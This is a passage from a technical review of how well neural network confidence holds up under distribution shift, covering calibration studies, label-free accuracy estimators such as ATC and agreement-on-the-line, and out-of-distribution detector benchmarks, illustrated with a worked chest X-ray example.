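Ovadia and colleagues also gave the networks inputs that belonged to none of their classes. The digit networks received pictures of letters, and the CIFAR-10 networks received photographs of house numbers. These inputs had no correct labels, so the researchers could not calculate calibration error. They instead plotted each method's confidence and entropy, assuming that high entropy is right for such inputs.

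On the letters, most methods gave low entropy and high confidence. On the house numbers, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy. That is hard to interpret as a success, because dividing the logits by a constant above 1 raises the entropy for every input, familiar or not. The histograms can show that a network is very confident on kinds of input absent from its training data, but they can't establish how confident it should have been.

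For text and for a set of bacterial DNA sequences, the researchers mixed familiar and unfamiliar inputs and counted every answer about an unfamiliar input as wrong. This makes it possible to measure accuracy, but the result depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs. For the DNA sequences, the networks were trained on ten classes of bacteria and tested on those and sixty others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

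### Newer networks

The 2019 image networks were convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across a picture. Vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and relate them to one another, came into wide use soon after. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested 180 networks, old and new, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). Calibration still got worse as corruption increased, but much more slowly in vision transformers and in another non-convolutional design. Larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean pictures but better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones.

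Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that better calibration on clean data usually didn't carry over to shifted data, but Minderer and colleagues later found that the network designs with the best calibration on clean data were also the best calibrated on shifted data. Both findings can be true because the earlier study mostly compared ways of adding uncertainty to the same network, while the later one compared different networks. A developer choosing between temperature scaling and an ensemble therefore can't rely on a clean test set, though one choosing between two architectures perhaps can.

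Later work weakens even that limited reassurance. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that more recent designs have too little confidence on clean ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was right on 86.2% of the pictures and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. Corrupting the pictures raised the ECE of the older networks and lowered that of the newer ones. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected by the original procedure, where the ECE rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for older networks and fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for newer ones.

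This looks like good news, but some of it is a coincidence. Imagine a network that gives every clean picture 70% confidence and is right on 85%. On corrupted pictures its confidence is 65% and so is its accuracy. Its calibration has become perfect, although its confidence dropped by 5 points while its accuracy dropped by 20. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in old and new networks alike, and the newer ones had started on the other side of the line. (Hekler and colleagues did find that the newer networks moved less, which is a real improvement.)

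Temperature scaling can make calibration worse in this situation. To correct the imaginary network on clean pictures, a developer would divide its logits by 0.49, which raises a confidence of 70% to 85%. On corrupted pictures, the same constant raises a well-calibrated 65% to 78%. EVA, one of the newer networks, behaved this way, and temperature scaling increased its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest strengths of corruption.

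The warning about temperature scaling still holds, and for some networks it has become more serious. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of networks for satellite images, the constant fitted on clean images barely changed calibration under heavy cloud, where the ECE was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. The same problem affects predictions of numbers. Conformal methods use held-out labelled examples to set the width of an interval so that it contains the true value a chosen share of the time. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), four such methods came close to their target coverage on all seven unshifted data sets, where the lowest coverage was 94.6%. Under the hardest shift, every method that had to answer on all inputs, including ensembles, fell short of its target.

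### Are ensembles still the best choice?

Several later studies have repeated the comparison. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) follows the 2019 protocol on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version. At the strongest corruption, a single network had 56% accuracy and an ECE of 0.32. Deep ensembles again had the best accuracy and calibration, and dropout again gave some of the same benefit. BatchEnsemble, a less compute-intensive method whose members share most of their weights, behaved much like a single network.

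Naturally shifted data are a harder test. WILDS is a collection of ten labelled data sets from real applications, in which the test examples come from different places, times or people than the training examples. One contains animal photographs from automatic cameras, with test photographs from new camera locations. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compared many methods on six of these data sets. Ensembles of convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than single models by a wide margin. Ensembles did not help on two text tasks that used a pretrained transformer. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained weights. They also found that ensembles mainly lower confidence, so averaging models that were already fairly well calibrated tended to make the confidence too low.

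Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks for eight tasks with natural shifts, including tasks on chest X-rays, mammograms and eye scans. Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than their members with every correction method tested. The researchers drew the three at random from a pool with several architectures, so they probably differed more than the members of an ordinary deep ensemble. Fitting temperature scaling to each member before averaging worked better than fitting it to the average on shifted data, but often worse on clean data. Networks that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, and ensembles of these pretrained networks were the best calibrated.

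The advantage of ensembles has therefore held up fairly well for images, but pretrained text models are an important exception. Even without a shift, ensembles aren't better on every data set. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 50 random samples of the same data at each of several sizes and estimated the probability that dropout beats an ensemble on a proper scoring rule. On an energy efficiency data set, that probability was almost 1 with 50 training examples and 0.02 with 200. On a concrete data set, it was 0.45 with 200 examples. These problems are much smaller than ImageNet, but many medical data sets are small too. A published ranking based on one training set may not hold for another sample from the same source.

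### From corrupted photographs to a new hospital

Corrupting existing images is easier than collecting and labelling medical images from a new hospital, so it would be very convenient if tests on corrupted images could replace tests on the new hospital's images.

There is decent evidence that it sometimes does. Minderer and colleagues tested their networks on ImageNet-V2, on drawings and sculptures of ImageNet objects, and on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs. The networks that best combined accuracy and calibration on the original test set generally still did so on these sets. Hekler and colleagues, however, found that confidence rose relative to accuracy under both artificial and natural shifts. Results on ImageNet-A call for some caution because its makers chose pictures that ResNet-50, a convolutional network, misclassified, which puts that network at a disadvantage in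 comparisons.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) makes the boldest case for testing on artificially corrupted images. It compares how well networks label each part of a street scene in such images and in real adverse driving conditions. The correlation was very strong, and the paper concludes that photographing the real conditions is unnecessary. That conclusion goes too far, because the correlation shows only that networks which do well on one set tend to do well on the other. It would be just as strong if every network lost another ten points of accuracy in real fog. The study also measured how well the networks labelled the scenes, and a network can keep its place in that ranking while its confidence is badly wrong.

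The evidence on calibration methods is less favourable. Energy-based calibration had the best results on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when its inventors combined it with a second method that adjusts the temperature for unusual inputs. On natural shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues found that the second method helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The energy-based method did well, but they traced its advantage to the unrelated photographs of textures that it uses during calibration. When they added the same photographs to ordinary temperature scaling, it did at least as well, so the more complicated method offered no benefit over it on these shifts. The textures often made calibration worse on unshifted data, and they didn't help ensembles.

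Results on one kind of image may also not carry over to another. Hekler and colleagues retrained several networks to classify skin lesions and then corrupted the test images. The ECE rose with the corruption for every design, including the two whose ECE had fallen on ImageNet. The researchers attribute the advantage of those two on ImageNet to extensive training on similar images, which was not available for skin lesions. A corruption test for a medical network should at least use medical images.

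A deeper problem is that corruption changes only the appearance of the inputs. A blurred test set contains exactly as many cases of pneumonia as the original, while a new hospital may have more or fewer. In the chest X-ray task that Roschewitz and colleagues used, the scanners, the patients and the frequency of disease all changed together. The weather data in Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, show how large such a combined change can be. They trained models on tropical, dry and mild climates and tested them on snowy and polar ones at another time of year. A single model's accuracy at predicting the type of precipitation fell from 66.7% to 44.5%, and an ensemble's from 68.2% to 46.7%. The most common type made up 37.9% of the familiar cases and 30.0% of the shifted ones, so the class frequencies had changed as well. (These were decision-tree models, but the data would pose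 the same problem for a deep network.)

Even when a shift is real, poor results may have a cause other than the uncertainty method. One WILDS data set contains tissue slides from several hospitals, and its test slides come from a hospital not seen in training. Seligmann and colleagues found that much of the loss in performance on this data set came from batch normalization, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values using averages from the training data. They therefore considered the data set less useful for comparing uncertainty methods fairly. An evaluator who didn't know about the layer could easily have blamed the uncertainty method.

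Corruption tests are still worth running, because a network whose confidence stays at 95% on badly blurred films is unlikely to do better on films from an old machine. But even if the network passes, the second hospital needs labels for its own films, though perhaps not many, to learn how far to trust a prediction made with 80% confidence. With 300 labelled films and an accuracy of around 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 2.3 percentage points, so the hospital could easily detect average confidence that was ten points too high.

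## Can uncertainty be checked on new data that have no labels?

The second hospital will have thousands of new films long before it has trusted diagnoses for them. It can run the network on every film and record how often the network predicts each class and with what confidence. Several methods estimate accuracy or calibration from these records, and on some shifts their estimates are within one or two percentage points of the true values. But no method can work on every shift, because the network's accuracy on the same unlabelled films can be very different depending on what the correct diagnoses are.

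### One set of films, two accuracies

Suppose a network classifies films as pneumonia or normal by looking for a single feature, a shadow. At the first hospital, the two classes are equally common. The shadow appears on 90% of pneumonia films and 30% of normal ones, so 60% of all films have it. Of the films with a shadow, 75% show pneumonia, and of the films without one, 87.5% are normal. The network predicts pneumonia when it finds a shadow and normal when it doesn't, and its confidence matches these two percentages, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its accuracy is 80%.

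At the second hospital, 78% of films have a shadow. One possible reason is covariate shift, where shadows are more common but a film with a shadow still has a 75% chance of showing pneumonia. Another is label shift. If an epidemic has raised pneumonia to 80% of cases, and films in each class look the same as before, the share with a shadow is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, which is also 78%.

| At the second hospital | Covariate shift | Label shift |
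|---|---|---|
| Films with a shadow | 78% | 78% |
| Average confidence | 77.75% | 77.75% |
| Pneumonia among films with a shadow (the network's figure is 75%) | 75% | 92.3% |
| Normal among films without a shadow (the network's figure is 87.5%) | 87.5% | 63.6% |
| Accuracy | 77.75% | 86% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.19 |

The hospital can observe only the first two rows, which are the same in both cases. Any method that uses only these data must therefore give the same accuracy estimate in both, and in one of them that estimate will be wrong by at least 4.1 percentage points. More unlabelled films would not help. With no assumption about the shift, the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%.

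### When unlabelled data determine the accuracy

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose we know the joint distribution $p_s(x,y)$ of inputs and labels at the first hospital, the source, and have enough unlabelled films from the second hospital, the target, to know its input distribution $p_t(x)$ exactly. We still don't know $p_t(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input at the second hospital. Garg and colleagues show that we can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy there if and only if our assumptions about the shift leave just one possible $p_t(y \mid x)$.

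If only one version of the label probabilities fits everything we know, we can use it to calculate any classifier's accuracy. To prove the converse, suppose two versions, $p$ and $p'$, both fit but differ on some films that really occur. We can then build a classifier that predicts "normal" wherever $p$ gives pneumonia a higher probability than $p'$ does, and "pneumonia" wherever $p$ gives it a lower one. On every one of those films, the classifier is more likely to be wrong if $p$ is true than if $p'$ is. Its accuracy therefore depends on which version is true, and we can't tell that from the data.

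The theorem is about classifiers in general, and particular classifiers can be exceptions. Garg and colleagues also claim that, in an example with two bell-shaped classes, covariate shift and label shift give different errors for every classifier. This claim is too strong because of a sign error in the proof. If the classes are equally common in the source and the classifier divides them exactly halfway, both shifts give the same error. The theorem is unaffected because it requires only one classifier whose accuracy is ambiguous.

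The same argument applies to calibration, which also depends on the label frequencies at the second hospital. Some films have a higher probability of pneumonia under $p$ than under $p'$. Suppose a network assigns the average of their probabilities under $p$ to all of these films and to no others. The network is perfectly calibrated on this group if $p$ is true, but it overstates the risk if $p'$ is true.

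Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, shows that for two classes, a perfect method for estimating accuracy on any unlabelled set would also give perfect calibration, and the reverse. If we knew the network was right on 92.3% of the films it labels as pneumonia, we would know that 92.3% of them show pneumonia, and that is the probability it should have given. The same goes for estimating how common each class is, which Moreo calls quantification. Switching from one of these three problems to another therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty.

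### Reusing the old labels

Covariate shift and label shift are both strong enough assumptions to settle the missing probabilities. Under covariate shift, $p_t(y \mid x)$ equals $p_s(y \mid x)$, so the evaluator can reuse the labelled films from the first hospital. Each film counts for more or less depending on how common such films are at the second hospital:

$$\text{accuracy at the second hospital} = \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{prediction is right}]\right]$$

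$\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over the first hospital's films, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The ratio is the importance weight. In the example, films with a shadow have a weight of 0.78/0.60 = 1.3, and films without one have a weight of 0.22/0.40 = 0.55. The weighted accuracy is 0.6 × 1.3 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.55 × 0.875, or 77.75%. With the same weights, the ECE is 0.

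If the real cause is an epidemic, both numbers are wrong. The method also fails when the second hospital has a kind of film that the first never had. For example, if the second hospital's films include a misfiled knee film, no labelled film resembles it, so reweighting the labelled films can't account for it.

Real films have many features, and nobody knows $p_s(x)$ or $p_t(x)$ for them. A common workaround is to train another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and convert its probabilities into weights. Moreo tested two calibration methods designed for covariate shift, CPCS and TransCal, on film and business reviews. The networks learned from one source of reviews and then classified mixtures with a growing share from another. In the average ranking, neither method beat Platt scaling, a simple correction that uses only labelled data from before the shift.

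A hospital may also face several changes at once. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most research on estimating performance makes strong assumptions about where the change originates. The paper studies cases where the population changes and the data also develop faults. If the new hospital has sicker patients and a failing X-ray detector, weights that correct only for the change in patients will not give the right estimate of accuracy.

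Under label shift, the weights belong to classes instead of inputs. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, analyse two ways to find them. The first uses the network's error rates on the old data. Our network predicts pneumonia for 90% of pneumonia films and 30% of normal ones, and now it predicts pneumonia for 78% of all films. If $\pi$ is the new share of pneumonia cases, then

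$$0.9\,\pi + 0.3\,(1-\pi) = 0.78$$

and $\pi$ is 0.8. Pneumonia has gone from 50% to 80% of cases, so its weight is 1.6, and the weight for normal films is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The equation has a unique solution only because the network treats the two classes differently. If it predicted pneumonia for 60% of both, its predictions would reveal nothing about $\pi$.

The second method is to choose the class frequencies that make the network's outputs on the new films most likely. It uses the stated probabilities as well as the predicted classes, and in experiments its squared error was between a half and a tenth of the first method's. But the probabilities must be calibrated on the old data. If our network gave 90% instead of 75% to films with a shadow, this method would put pneumonia at 88% of cases instead of 80%. The first method would still give the right answer, because the predicted classes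 wouldn't change.

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) use these weights to estimate calibration error in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*. Their method groups films by the network's output, as for ordinary ECE, and estimates the new label frequencies in each group. Among the old films, 45% had both a shadow and pneumonia. Multiplying by the pneumonia weight of 1.6 gives an estimated 72% of new films with both. Since 78% of new films have a shadow, the estimated frequency of pneumonia among those with a shadow is 0.72/0.78, or 92.3%. The network gives them a 75% probability of pneumonia, a gap of 17.3 points. The gap for films without a shadow is 23.9 points. Averaging the two gaps, weighted by each group's share of new films, gives the 0.19 in the table.

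Popordanoska and colleagues report reliable estimates on several image collections and networks of different depths. The estimates improved when they supplied the true weights, so some of the error came from estimating the class frequencies. On the CIFAR data, they created the shifts by changing how many examples each class had, which guaranteed that the label-shift assumption held. The assumption would fail if a new scanner made pneumonia look fainter, or if patients had a disease that the first hospital never saw.

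Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. If 95% of the new films had a shadow, label shift alone could not explain it, because even if every patient had pneumonia, only 90% of the films would have one. With 78%, both explanations remain possible.

### A threshold on confidence

Many estimators don't require the user to name the kind of shift. The simplest uses the network's average confidence on the new films as an estimate of its accuracy. This estimate is right if the network is calibrated on those films, but calibration often fails when the data shift. Garg and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works in three steps.

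1. Measure accuracy on labelled source films. Suppose it is 80%.
2. Find the confidence that 80% of those films exceed. Suppose it is 0.72.
3. Count the share of new, unlabelled films with confidence above 0.72. If it is 65%, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

ATC can work even if the network is wrong on many films above the threshold. Suppose that 80 of 100 source films are above it and the network is wrong on 8 of them. The network must then be right on 8 of the 20 films below it, because ATC sets the threshold so that the number of source films above it equals the number the network gets right. ATC assumes that errors above the threshold and correct predictions below it will also be equal in number on the new data. If 65 of 100 new films are above the threshold, but the network is wrong on 20 of those and right on only 5 of the others, its accuracy is 50% and ATC's estimate of 65% is 15 points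 too high.

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with earlier estimators on many data sets. The table shows some of their results, as the average distance between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points. All the methods used temperature-scaled networks, and ATC used negative entropy instead of confidence. The next part explains the method in the disagreement column.

| Shift | Average confidence | Importance weighting by confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
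|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new subgroups | 29.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

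ATC was clearly the best of the four, but even it was wrong by an average of 11 and 18 points in the last two rows. In those rows, the classes stay the same but their contents change, as when a network learns "dog" from some breeds and is then tested on others. A hospital faces much the same problem when its patients have forms of a disease that were missing from the training data.

Garg and colleagues also analyze a simple case in which a classifier relies on both a genuine sign of the class and a misleading shortcut, such as a mark on the film that happened to go with pneumonia at the first hospital. They prove that if the only change in the new data is how often the shortcut points to the right class, ATC's estimate converges on the true accuracy. But if the range of the genuine sign shrinks, so that the strongest cases disappear, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

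ATC has also done well in later work. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) includes a test on cardiac images with artificial shifts, using test sets that contained only the two rarest classes. ATC's error was 3.2 points, compared with 15.1 for average confidence and 9.8 for average confidence after temperature scaling. Much of the difference came from the rare classes, since adjusting the confidence separately for each class reduced the temperature-scaled average's error to 4.4 points. The choice of score mattered even more. ATC's error was 18.8 points when it used energy, a score calculated from the logits.

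### Disagreement between networks

Two networks can't both be right when they give different answers for the same film. Disagreement therefore gives some information about error without labels, though perhaps not much. If each network is wrong on 20% of films, they could disagree on as many as 40% of films, or on none if they make identical mistakes.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the rate at which two networks disagreed was close to their error rate. They trained pairs of networks with the same design on the same pictures, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the data. For CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%. When the networks instead learned from separate halves of the data, the figures were 34.1% and 35.4%.

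They explain this with calibration. When a share $q$ of the networks in a large ensemble vote for pneumonia on a film, two networks picked at random disagree on it with probability $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$. If the ensemble is calibrated, a share $q$ of all such films show pneumonia. A random network is wrong with probability $1-q$ on the films that show pneumonia and $q$ on the rest, so its error rate is also $2q(1-q)$. With 80% of the votes for pneumonia, both rates are 32%.

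Now suppose only half of those films show pneumonia. The disagreement is still 32%, but the error rate rises to 50%. If every network predicts pneumonia for every misfiled knee film, the disagreement on the knee films is 0% and the error rate is 100%.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the equality on four styles of picture: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, it held approximately for most combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs. The disagreement rates would not have identified these three combinations in advance.

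Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the reasoning is circular. Disagreement equals error if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, but checking calibration requires labels for those data, and anyone who has the labels can measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal also show that the expected disagreement is the error rate implied by the ensemble's probabilities. With 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, calibration got worse as disagreement increased, even on ordinary test images, and was worse still on shifted ones. The theory is therefore least reliable on the inputs where a warning would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues accepted the point and added it to their paper as a caveat.

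Kirsch and Gal's objection is right about the theory, but disagreement can still be informative. In their own experiments, error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the calibration measures do not explain this relationship.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar regularity that doesn't require calibration. Earlier researchers had plotted many networks' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on familiar data, and often found a straight line after applying a probit transformation to both axes. Baek and colleagues did the same for the rate at which pairs of networks agree. Whenever the accuracies lay close to a line, so did the agreement rates, and the two lines were nearly identical. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an evaluator can fit the agreement line and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on the new data from its known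 accuracy on familiar data.

On CIFAR-10.1, a new set of pictures made to resemble CIFAR-10, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on the familiar pictures, the agreement line gives 88.6% accuracy on the new ones, and the line through the true accuracies gives 87.9%. A refined version of the method, which also uses each network's own agreement with the others, had the following average errors, in percentage points.

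| Shift | Agreement line | ATC | Average confidence | Plain disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

In the last two rows, neither accuracy nor agreement lay on a line. On the tissue slides, networks that were equally accurate on familiar hospitals differed widely in accuracy on the new one. An evaluator could have seen from the scattered agreement rates that the estimate was unreliable, which is an advantage over ATC, which has no such check. The method needs at least three networks, but these can be copies of one network saved at different stages of training. With such copies, the average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

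The theorem still applies to this check. Suppose the second hospital records pneumonia only after a positive laboratory test, while the first accepted a doctor's judgement. The films from the two hospitals could be exactly alike. The networks would then agree as often as before, the agreement rates would lie on a perfect line, and the estimate would be the old accuracy, but the true accuracy could be much lower. The check also can't distinguish the two cases at the start of this section, because each network gives the same answers under covariate shift as under label shift.

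### Judging a network by its own confidence

Average confidence, ATC and plain disagreement all use the network's outputs to judge how good those outputs are. They work when a network becomes less confident, or less consistent, as it gets worse. If it becomes confidently wrong, all three can miss the problem.

The circularity matters even more when the aim is to check calibration. If an evaluator uses average confidence as the estimate of accuracy, the estimated gap between the two is always zero. A common refinement, the difference of confidences, adds the change in average confidence to the accuracy on source data, so the estimated gap is always the same as on the source data. Neither method can detect that overall calibration has become worse. ATC and the agreement line can, because their estimates may differ from the average confidence. But they estimate only an average gap, in which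 overconfidence on some films can cancel underconfidence on others.

An accurate estimate of the average could still be very useful. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) studies networks that classify the points of a graph, such as products linked by shared buyers. The recalibration method worked well on every data set with only a single temperature when it was given the true accuracy on the shifted data. Its label-free estimate of accuracy tracked the true accuracy fairly closely under an artificial shift but was too high on two of the data sets. The paper concludes that estimating accuracy is the main obstacle.

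Outside information can reduce the circularity. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares a detector's outputs with the class frequencies in its training data instead of the frequencies the detector predicts. Most of the error-rate estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true rate, and they were less sensitive to changes in the detector's predictions than average confidence was. But the training frequencies are a good reference only if the real frequencies have stayed about the same, so label shift would undermine this method.

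Labelled examples of other shifts can also help. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an evaluator on labelled collections to predict a new model's accuracy on an unlabelled one. This may fail if the next shift is unlike the earlier ones. Garg and colleagues had earlier tested a simpler version by fitting the difference of confidences to labelled shifts among familiar subgroups of living things. On new subgroups, the fit reduced the average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 without fitting. Testing on more kinds of shift helps, and *ALSA* (2025) covers corrupted pictures, product reviews and data that change over time, among others. A low average error across these shifts is good evidence that a method will work on similar ones.

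The second hospital can still use these estimators to decide which films or departments to investigate first. If two estimators disagree, at least one of their assumptions is wrong, but estimators that agree may share a mistake. The hospital can distinguish covariate shift from label shift with a few diagnoses, which it could not do with any number of unlabelled films. Among 50 films with a shadow, about 38 would show pneumonia under covariate shift and about 46 under label shift.

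## How do researchers compare detectors of unfamiliar inputs?

OOD detectors are supposed to identify the films that the second hospital should keep away from the network, which an estimate of accuracy over thousands of films can't do. Detectors are easy to test because the tests require no diagnoses, and hundreds of papers propose or compare them. But a detector can rank first on one set of test images and do worse than the simplest baseline on another.

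### The standard test

A typical comparison has four steps.

1. Train a network on one data set, such as the ten classes of CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a second data set with entirely different classes, such as photographs of house numbers, and treat it as OOD.
3. Compute the detector's score for test images from both data sets.
4. Measure how well the scores separate the two.

Most papers report two or three measures. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random OOD image a higher score than a random in-distribution one. The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags. A lower threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of in-distribution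 images pass.

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 chest X-rays and 1,000 knee X-rays. At the threshold where it flags 50 of the chest X-rays as unfamiliar, it flags 800 of the knee X-rays and misses the other 200, so its FPR95 is 20%.

Papers define FPR95 differently. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) uses the definition above. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that many later papers build on, counts the OOD images as the positive cases. Its FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. If our detector, with the same scores as before, has to flag 300 chests to catch 950 knees, its FPR95 is 30% by this definition.

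FPR95 is also much noisier than AUROC, because it depends on a single threshold. *RankOOD* (2025) lists results for softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 over repeated training runs. The AUROC, multiplied by 100 as is usual in this field, is 88.0 with a spread of 0.25 points, and the FPR95 is 48.2 with a spread of 3.9. In the same list, temperature scaling has a slightly better AUROC than plain softmax and an FPR95 almost three points worse, but neither difference is larger than the spread.

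### What the detectors compute

With nearly every new detector, researchers try to beat a baseline called the maximum softmax probability, which is the network's confidence. The baseline treats low confidence as a sign that the input is OOD.

The energy score uses the logits directly:

$$E = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

For the chest film with logits 2, 1 and −1, the energy is −2.35. Another image with logits −3, −4 and −6 would have the same softmax probabilities, including 70.5% for pneumonia, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Its energy would be 2.65, so the energy score can separate the two images.

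The Mahalanobis score works one step earlier in the network, with the features, which are the values in the last layer before the logits. If $h$ is the list of features for an image, $\mu_c$ is their average over training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how features vary within a class, the score is

$$D = \min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

This score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of the usual variation. Suppose one feature typically varies by 2 units within a class and another varies independently by 0.5. An image 2 units from the average on only the first feature scores 1, while an image 2 units away on only the second scores 16.

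Ensemble disagreement needs several networks and scores an input by the part of their entropy that researchers usually interpret as epistemic. This score was 0.71 bits for the X-ray on which four networks' predictions split into two opposing groups.

Many newer detectors modify one of these. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before it computes the logits, and ASH removes most of the values in a late layer and simplifies the rest. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images instead of to the class averages. ViM adds to the logits a measure of how far the features deviate from the directions in which training images vary.

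### One film in a thousand

Benchmarks often contain about as many OOD images as in-distribution ones, but a hospital may see very few misfiled knee films. The detector from the knee example keeps 95% of in-distribution inputs and catches 80% of OOD inputs. The table shows its results on a balanced test and on a million films of which 0.1% are OOD.

| | Balanced test | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution films | 1,000 | 999,000 |
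| OOD films | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 50 | 49,950 |
| Correct alarms | 800 | 800 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 94% | 1.6% |

AUROC and FPR95 are the same in both columns because neither depends on how common OOD films are. The hospital might still accept the detector, since its staff would find 80% of the OOD films by checking about 5% of all films. But they would find nothing unusual in 98 of every 100 flagged films, and might stop looking carefully. For at least half of the alarms to be right, the detector would have to catch 800 OOD films while flagging at most 800 of the 999,000 familiar ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.08% instead of 5%. FPR95 doesn't measure how many OOD films the detector would catch at such a strict threshold.

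The precision-recall area does depend on the mix of familiar and OOD inputs. A detector that assigns scores at random gets an area about equal to the share of OOD inputs in the test. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn to act by trial and error, pairs every anomalous reading with a normal one, so random scores get about 0.5. The ImageNet part of OpenOOD compares 45,000 familiar images with 49,000 images from one OOD set and 5,879 from another. Random scores would get about 0.52 on the first and 0.12 on the second, so the raw areas are hard to compare. At the hospital, random scores would get 0.001.

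### A third data set

With only two data sets, a detector can do well by learning what the second one looks like. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) demonstrated this in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* by training an ordinary classifier to tell two data sets apart. The classifier was almost perfect on new images from the same two data sets.

To fix this, Shafaei and colleagues added a third data set. The detector's developer may use the first data set and an OOD set to fit the detector and choose its threshold, but the final test uses an OOD set that the developer has not used. Shafaei and colleagues rotated seven image collections and two kinds of random noise through these roles, which gave 46 pairs and 308 triplets. On the triplets, the classifier's average accuracy fell to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

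Detectors with less freedom to adapt lost less accuracy. ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters each image before computing the confidence, did best on larger images, but its average accuracy there was still below 80%. Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble did worse than a simple classifier fitted to the logits. Some of these losses may be due to the thresholds, because a threshold that suits one OOD set may not suit the next. AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, but a hospital has to choose one before it knows what inputs will arrive, so accuracy seems the more realistic measure here.

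*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) notes that many studies still use the two-data-set test, for example by training on CIFAR-10 and testing on house numbers.

A subtler version of this problem affects studies with several OOD sets. Some developers fit a detector to part of an OOD set and test it on the rest. The detector then can't score well by memorising individual images, but it can still learn to recognise the data set. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured the effect on 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. They tested each detector once on unused images from an OOD set it was fitted to, and once on an OOD set they withheld completely.

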